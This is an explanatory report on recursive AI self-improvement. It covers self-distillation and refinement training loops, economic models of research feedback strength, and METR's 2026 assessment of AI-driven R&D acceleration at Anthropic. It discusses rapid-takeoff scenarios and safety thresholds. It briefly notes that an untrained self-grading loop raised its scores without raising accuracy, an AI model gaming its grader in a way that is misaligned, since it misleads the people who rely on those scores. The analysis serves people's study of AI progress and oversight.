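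DeepSeek's tests of each training stage give rough evidence of whether skill at reasoning improves general answers. The quality score for those answers rose by about 6 points after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and by about 25 in the last stage, which added general requests. This suggests that skill at reasoning improved general answers, but much less than direct practice did. The comparison isn't controlled, because the stages differed in other ways too. The evidence is also limited to a model from January 2025, and giving good chatbot answers is very different from having the judgement needed to run a research project. METR's finding about faster progress at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it isn't evidence about that judgement either.

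### What models have taken over

Models have largely replaced people in writing worked solutions for mathematics, programming and exam-style science. They can also write useful practice problems when a program or proof checker marks the answers, although without guidance their problems tend to become repetitive or contrived. Models have been less successful at replacing the answer key. Self-grading can improve a model for a round or more, and J-Zero's ten rounds are the best sign that the improvement could last longer, but J-Zero took its first Judge from outside the system.

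People are still involved in choosing what a model should become good at and in testing whether a loop is working. This matters because the loops tend to fail without obvious signs. The untrained grader's scores rose while accuracy stayed flat, and only a comparison with known answers revealed the problem. None of these systems produced data about the messy workplaces that Transformer described, either. They practised on questions that fit into a prompt, and for most jobs somebody would first have to find out what the right questions are.

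## Do the gains compound from round to round?

Even a loop that found its own questions could stop improving. Song's self-grading loop stopped within three rounds, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. Gains compound when one round's improvement helps produce more improvement in the next, and how much it helps determines whether progress levels off, stays steady or speeds up. Two experiments from late 2026 ran for dozens of small rounds, and their developers called both methods recursive self-improvement.

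### A teacher that changes with its student

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, trained a model in mathematics using a copy of itself that could see part of a correct solution. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy, the teacher, goes through that solution token by token. It also sees the start of a correct solution, and at each point it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
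3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated model becomes both student and teacher for the next round.

The model also rewrites each of its solutions more briefly, and it trains on the rewrites that are shorter and still correct.

An earlier version of the method never updated the teacher. Yin and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave little help in correcting mistakes. At the end of a wrong solution, it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping there, even though it had access to the correct solution. When the teacher changes with the student, both become more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait", which often starts a correction. For a model with 8 billion weights, average accuracy on four competition tests reached 66.0% with a changing teacher and 41.0% with a frozen one. The later teachers were evidently better than the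 original, which is a kind of compounding.

Each round used only 16 problems. These are the results for a model with 14 billion weights:

| Round | Average accuracy (%) | Change since previous row (points) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | – | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9 | +4.5 | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6 | +16.7 | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4 | +23.8 | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2 | −1.2 | 20,050 |

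The gains kept growing through round 30, but by round 50 the score had fallen slightly and the answers were 26% longer.

Yin and colleagues conclude that training has to stop early. The student learns from the teacher to recheck its work, and the next teacher is a copy of the student, so the habit can keep growing after it stops helping. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, peaked at 26.9% accuracy in round 50 and fell to 1.5% by round 200. By then its answers averaged about 32,000 tokens, so most of them probably ran into the length limit. This resembles the feedback between Salvaggio's microphone and loudspeaker, except that the amplified habit was useful at first. Training on the shorter rewrites can delay the problem. Without them, the 4-billion-weight model fell from 60.0% in round 50 to 49.6% in round 200, but with them it reached 61.9%.

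The starting models could already do most of this with more thinking time. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Yin and colleagues turned it off for training and for the main tests. They also tested three of the untrained models with it turned on:

| Weights | Untrained, thinking off (%) | Trained, thinking off (%) | Untrained, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
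| 1.7 billion | 9.2 | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| 4 billion | 17.6 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.5 | 66.0 | 62.1 |

For the two larger models, turning on thinking mode would have provided more than 90% of the gain, with answers of about the same length. The trained models' remaining lead of two to four points is hard to interpret, because their scores come from the round that did best on these same tests. The 14-billion-weight model's jump to 66% probably has the same explanation, though this comparison didn't include it.

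They argue that longer answers alone don't explain the gains. They made the 8-billion-weight model trained with the older frozen-teacher method write 16,384 tokens per answer by adding "Wait" whenever it stopped, and it scored only 30.8%. This shows that making a model continue is different from making it reason well, but the thinking-mode results show that the starting model could already reason well. Better evidence of something new is that Google's Gemma-4-12B improved from 56.2% to 63.6% while its answers stayed the same length.

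### Solving the same problem again

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, left thinking mode on and trained a model without an answer key. The model solves a problem, then gets the same problem again with its own solution, which the prompt calls only "a previous attempt". The model can reuse, change or ignore that solution. It does this ten times, and the last answer counts.

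Training then aims to build the improvement into the weights. A frozen copy of the starting model sees the current model's first attempt, and the current model learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing that attempt. In the same way, the current model learns to refine a first attempt as if it had already seen the second. As the model improves, the attempts it supplies for the next round improve too. Each model trained for 100 rounds on the test questions, without the answers.

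Wu and colleagues averaged the results over five mathematics competitions:

| Weights | Starting model, one attempt (%) | Starting model, ten refinements (%) | Trained model, one attempt (%) | Trained model, ten refinements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion | 55.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| 8 billion | 60.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 |

After training, the two larger models did worse with one attempt than their starting versions did with ten refinements. Training had captured about 70% of what extra thinking time could already achieve. But with ten refinements each, all three trained models beat their starting versions by 5 to 11 points. Refining added about 8 points on average after training, up from 6.6 before, so the trained models still benefited from thinking for longer. This partly supports Gwern's fourth premise, that a new model can solve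 problems its predecessor couldn't solve in the same long thinking time.

Part of the gain came from training on the test questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score rose by 4 to 7.5 points on the competitions it had trained on, but by only 2 or 3 points when it was trained on one competition and tested on three others.

The researchers' own theory also predicts a ceiling. Each refinement corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a correct one with probability b. Accuracy stops changing when the two effects balance:

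limit = f ÷ (f + b)

On two of the competitions, each refinement by the 4-billion-weight model corrected about 3.8% of its wrong answers (f) and spoiled about 2.0% of its correct ones (b). If the model has solved 540 problems out of 1,000, the next refinement corrects about 18 of the 460 wrong answers and spoils about 11 of the correct ones. Once it has solved 660, it corrects about 13 and spoils about 13, so the total stops rising. Wu and colleagues calculated this limit separately for each competition and got an average of 65.4%.

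In an idealised version of the training, the model's first attempt after n rounds is as good as the starting model's attempt n + 1, and its second is as good as attempt 2(n + 1). After nine rounds, its first two attempts would match the starting model's tenth and twentieth. One refinement would then achieve as much as ten of the starting model's, so the model is getting better at improving its answers. But it only approaches the starting model's limit faster and never passes it.

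Real training doesn't follow the idealised version exactly. With ten refinements, the trained 4-billion-weight model averaged 67.4% on the two competitions, 2 points above the predicted limit. That is about one extra problem in fifty, too few on tests of this size to show that training raised the limit.

### What the next equal gain costs

Extra compute usually has diminishing returns. When OpenAI announced o1, it published graphs of accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, both with more training and with more time to answer, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 50% at a cost of 10 cents per question, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A score of 60% would cost $1 per question, 70% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

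The returns also depend on how the model uses the compute. When Yin and colleagues doubled the forced answer length from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues gained much more by letting a model build on its earlier attempts. By its fifth attempt, their 4-billion-parameter model had beaten a majority vote over ten separate answers while generating 69% fewer tokens.

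Less is public about reinforcement learning. Its scaling laws, the formulas that predict results from compute, "remain largely unpublished", according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In Yue's small run, most of the gain on new problems came in the first third of training, though the run repeated its training problems many times, which probably exaggerated the slowdown.

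Cunningham and colleagues say that, for training compute in general, capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figures imply that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. If a company has to raise its spending on a training run from $10 million to $100 million to gain 15 points, it has to spend $1 billion to gain the next 15, unless better methods or cheaper chips lower the cost.

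Gains can compound despite diminishing returns, because distillation can lower the cost of reaching a given score. In the example above, the company could pay $1 per question to reach 60%, train on the answers and get a model that scores 60% for 10 cents. If a tenfold increase in spending still adds 10 points, the new model reaches 70% for $1 instead of $10. This works only if training raises the whole line of score against spending. Yin's method mostly moved a model along its existing line, while Wu's seems to have raised the line a little.

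### A simple model of feedback

Suppose engineers produce one unit of improvement, and each unit leads to r further units in the next round. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| r | Gain in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
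| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.07 | 5.16 | 26 |

At r = 0.4, feedback adds two thirds to the original improvement and then practically stops. If a company's engineers keep producing improvements of their own, each improvement gets the same boost, so the company would progress 1.67 times as fast as it would without the loop, but it wouldn't keep speeding up. At r = 1.2, every round brings a larger improvement than the last, even if the engineers do nothing after the first round.

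This model's main weakness is that r can change. In Yin's 14-billion-weight run, the second ten rounds gained 3.7 times as much as the first ten, and the third ten gained 1.4 times as much as the second, but then the gains stopped. A ratio above 1 over a few rounds therefore doesn't show that the gains will continue.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar quantity for AI research, the "recursive reproduction number", much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, their effects fade. Growing difficulty can bring the number back below 1 after a period of self-amplification.

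### Estimating the feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, model the research loop and try to measure its strength. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. Greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find further gains in efficiency. The strength of this loop is a product of three numbers:

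feedback strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

They estimate each number as follows:

- **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
- **Effect of capability on research.** Based on how much AI companies' engineers say AI helps them, one extra ECI point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.
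- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** They assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra training compute, which gives a value of about 6.5.

The result is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The loop would sustain itself if the result were above 1, which would require a productivity gain of about 15% per point instead of 9%.

Making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 ECI points. At 9% per point, that makes research a little under four times as productive. But with a return of 1, keeping up the same percentage growth takes ten times as much research, because further gains are harder to find. The rest has to come from more people and chips.

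If a feedback strength of 0.59 plays the same role as r, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, so the loop would still eventually more than double the effect of the people and chips a company adds. Unlike in the simple model, progress continues even if the company adds no people or chips, because its existing staff keep working, but the percentage growth falls over time.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Keeping their other numbers fixed, simple arithmetic gives:

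| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain per point needed (%) | Feedback strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18 | 0.49 |
| 3 times (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.00 | 15 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13 | 0.67 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7 | 1.23 |

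At the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the loop is weaker.

The 9% figure is also uncertain because it depends on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. These reports measure the total benefit of using AI, but the model needs the added benefit of one more point of capability.

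Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, based on budgets. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one ECI point is worth about the same as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on research as a whole is that figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. If the share were 10%, each point would make research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would need to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes its share, so this method can't yet produce an estimate.

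In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could die out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. He says it would need to be about five to ten times stronger, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1. Cunningham's 0.59 would only have to become 1.7 times as large to reach that threshold.

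Naam relies partly on data that OpenAI published about its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded on 80% of tasks of about 15 minutes, and did no better in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would expect them to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's, but thinks this doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

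Autonomous research would mean doing many such tasks in a row. If a project consisted of 20 short tasks, each with an independent 86% chance of success, a model would succeed at all of them about 5% of the time.

Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, later summarised the rest of his case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He expects each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress to need exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The later essay adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from their own model. They found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

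The OpenAI data are weaker evidence about feedback than about autonomy. They measure how often a model succeeds alone, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much the model speeds up research, including work where a person steps in. A model that fails one short task in seven can still save a researcher most of the time those tasks would have taken. So one could accept Naam's figures on autonomy and still think the feedback is strong.

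The share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers may explain some of the disagreement. If that share were 10%, the budget method would give a feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the same range that Naam's claim implies. The 10% is hypothetical, so this doesn't confirm his estimate, but it does show that two reasonable methods can give answers several times apart.

Naam's point about the lack of acceleration is the easiest to challenge, since METR's November study attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A lack of visible acceleration would also prove little, because according to Burtsev a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

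### One jump, steady progress or acceleration

A burst of fast progress can be a one-off jump, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They give two ways it could happen. First, some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, if code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Second, AI might speed up only some parts of training, probably those whose results are easy to check. Once those parts need almost no resources, the remaining parts limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. The company keeps its gains but returns to a slower pace of improvement.

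Progress can also stay fast for years without a self-sustaining loop, as long as companies keep adding resources. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, the combined effect is like multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, that adds about 16 to 18 points a year. More than half of this comes from larger training runs, so progress would slow considerably if companies ran short of money or electricity.

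Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI systems being able to speed up AI progress on their own, even if the number of researchers, the amount of compute and every other outside input stay fixed. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might get rapidly better at making algorithms more efficient, which is easy to measure, while improving much more slowly at work that needs scarce data. The loop would then sustain itself with little effect on the rest of the economy.

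Companies' resources also grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning explosive growth without limit, within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it assumes full automation of software research at the start, which is itself in dispute.

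Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes a common objection to this kind of forecast, which is that limited hardware could slow progress. Thousands of AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but still have to wait for chips to test them. If experiments are essential, each improvement in the AI researchers adds less progress than the last, and the feedback weakens just as automation becomes complete. Whitfill and a colleague tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

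How fast the gains compound also depends on how long each round takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. The paper argues that economic models have neglected it. With r = 1.2 and six months per round, the gain per round would grow by 44% a year. That is fast exponential growth, but capability would not become infinite at any finite date. For that to happen, the time per round would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. The paper also identifies a middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but capability still never becomes infinite in finite time.

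A jump, steady progress and a self-sustaining acceleration can all begin with the same rising curve. To tell them apart, Cunningham and colleagues most want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI systems.

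## What measurements at the AI companies show

METR saw much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish, though only at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI. This is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it's hard to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

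### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

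Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released
- records of training compute, and of how much more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become
- headcount, and which employees got credit for which advances
- the volume of code and the amount spent on running AI agents
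- staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could cut any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

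That's a reasonable worry about a list of new training methods, but Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate how strong the feedback is. Publishing everything might still not have settled that question. METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

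### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare the rate of progress before and after October 2025. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress on the index in one year as it previously made in two.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published about that model's abilities and risks, had estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three such models, which finished training between July and October.

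Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They make a one-off jump less likely, but they are only a few data points, and outsiders can't test the models.

The estimate also depends on where the faster trend starts. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April, it tried several starting points. If the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth had risen by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. A few months of unusually good or bad scores can change such an estimate a lot.

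METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR's best guess is about 2, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, which is a wider range than the confidence interval. The interval covers uncertainty in fitting the trend, but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, which the training cycle improves most easily, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. However, METR says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close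 to saturation, so a better model can score only slightly higher.

The earlier period could also have been unusually slow. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, and Anthropic didn't release a model that reasons at length until February 2025. If a more typical pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 28 would be only 1.4 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

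METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would supply 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR says the 80% estimate is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

It is more confident about training compute. Anthropic kept using more compute, but METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This makes the acceleration more surprising. If much of a company's progress comes from compute, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, progress from other sources has to speed up by far more than a factor of two to double the overall rate.

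Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year, training compute grows 4.5 times a year, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. Compute would then account for about 9.8 of the 15 points, and better methods and data for the other 5.2. For the index to rise 28.5 points a year with the same growth in compute, methods and data would have to contribute 18.7 points, or 3.6 times as much as before. These rough figures are illustrative and based on industry-wide trends, and Anthropic's own could be quite different.

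AI researchers aren't the only possible source of that improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credits AI with too much. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

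software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI systems. Combining this formula with the arithmetic above gives:

| Labour | R&D compute | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Unchanged | 3.6 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
| 3.6 times | 3.6 times | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.6 times | Unchanged | 2.0 times | 1.35 times |
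| Unchanged | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.27 times |

If labour and R&D compute both grew 3.6 times, the extra labour alone would account for about 39% of the acceleration and the extra compute alone for about 30%. The remaining 30% or so appears only because both grew together, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below 50%.

This is a good objection, but how much it matters depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic actually added, and we can't infer that from an incentive to add it. Also, if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made each experiment easier to set up, AI would in a sense deserve some credit for the added compute. That matters less if the question is whether the process could sustain itself without more chips, because then the purchase is an outside input whatever prompted it.

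Running AI agents also takes compute, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. Some of the apparent improvement in AI research may come from a company spending far more on running the models it already has. This speed-up is real, but it can last only as long as the company keeps paying for the compute.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and neither METR nor its critics describe AI systems that run the research themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". These findings are compatible with Ball's view that the study shows weak recursion.

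### Asking the staff, and counting code

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its earlier survey of technical workers, METR noted that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In May 2026 it also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

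Still, one can't dismiss the polls just because a twelvefold gain in personal productivity is so much larger than a doubling of overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same R&D compute makes software progress 3.9 times as fast, which doubles overall progress under the earlier figures for training compute. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the polls describe October and the index covers a year.

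Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what the code figure implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him.

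A simple formula shows what such an answer depends on. Let a be the importance of coding in a researcher's job:

total output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, total output grows by a factor of 2 when a is one third, 2.8 when a is one half, and 1.5 when a is one fifth. If AI systems write twice as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output grows by a factor of 1.6 when a is one third. An eightfold increase in code therefore probably means a substantial gain, but calculating it precisely requires knowing how the researchers spent their time and how good the code was.

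Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Claude might be rated as leading a project because it produced most of the output, even if a person made the most important decision.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied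 a speed-up of 1.97.

Here are the estimates together:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just below 2, possibly more |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's index estimate, November | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |

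The system cards did not find a sustained doubling, but this doesn't really conflict with METR's estimate. A speed-up of 1.5 is at the bottom of METR's interval, and 1.7 is well inside it. METR also had data from newer models. The system cards' test, whether progress has clearly doubled for a sustained period, is also stricter than a best estimate. A company with a best estimate of 1.9 can honestly say that progress has not yet clearly doubled, even if an outsider would round the same figure to "about twice".

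But the choice of question matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the company reports only that it hasn't shown a doubling, readers may wrongly think it is far from one. METR made this complaint, saying that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

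METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on the same day as the main study. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already reached dramatic acceleration.

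McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that the company would report how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its own safety policy. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave it a reason to emphasize its progress, because fast progress attracts investors, and a reason to downplay it, because crossing a danger threshold invites questions from regulators.

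### Measurements from elsewhere

Google DeepMind provided an early measurement of AI improving the training of its own successors. AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version, and builds on the best ones. It made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

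The difference between those two figures follows from Amdahl's law. For a 23% speed-up to save only 1% overall, that piece of code must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%. Google measured the result itself, but training time is a good thing to measure because it is clear whether a faster program saves chips. AlphaEvolve's 1% is therefore better supported than most of the larger figures, though the effect is much smaller.

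In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an AI "research intern". The intern works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified research tasks that would keep a skilled person busy for a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements, and people still set its research priorities. The claim concerns how long a task the system can handle, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. The company's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

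*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), the study of unpublished NeurIPS questions that Salvaggio cites, used more demanding judges. AI agents did the engineering on the questions from two papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and an author may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. But these judges knew the problem well and had no stake in the agents' success, which is rare among the measurements here. The result also fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI as an assistant.

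Public benchmarks give a broader picture of how quickly models have improved. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability. On three of them, two separate trends described the data best, one for models that reason at length and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch couldn't determine the rate precisely.

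| What somebody measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Share of research led by Claude | Anthropic, using its own models | 26% in August 2026 |
| Gemini's training time | Google DeepMind | 1% shorter |
| Length of research task an AI system can handle | OpenAI | A few days, under human direction |
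| Answers to unpublished research questions | The papers' authors, for Kirgis and colleagues | Rejected |
| Public capability trend | Epoch AI | Reasoning models 2 to 3 times as fast on three measures out of four |

These figures measure different things, so one can't average them. They are roughly what one would expect if AI had become very good at carrying out research tasks but still needed people to choose the tasks and judge the results. But the companies supplied the data for nearly all the favourable figures, and they decide which ones outsiders see.

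### Under a year to full RSI?

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings could put full RSI less than a year away. He notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck and that Anthropic's speed-up is several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for research led by Claude. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

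How soon that happens depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share was exactly 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, would pass 50% as early as October 2026 and reach 99% by about June 2027. Two points aren't enough to show which curve is right, and the last few per cent may include the work that is hardest for AI.

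Anthropic's measure counts supervised projects as led by Claude, so even a share of 100% wouldn't be full RSI if people still supervised the work. The extrapolation also assumes models will learn to make good decisions about what to build.

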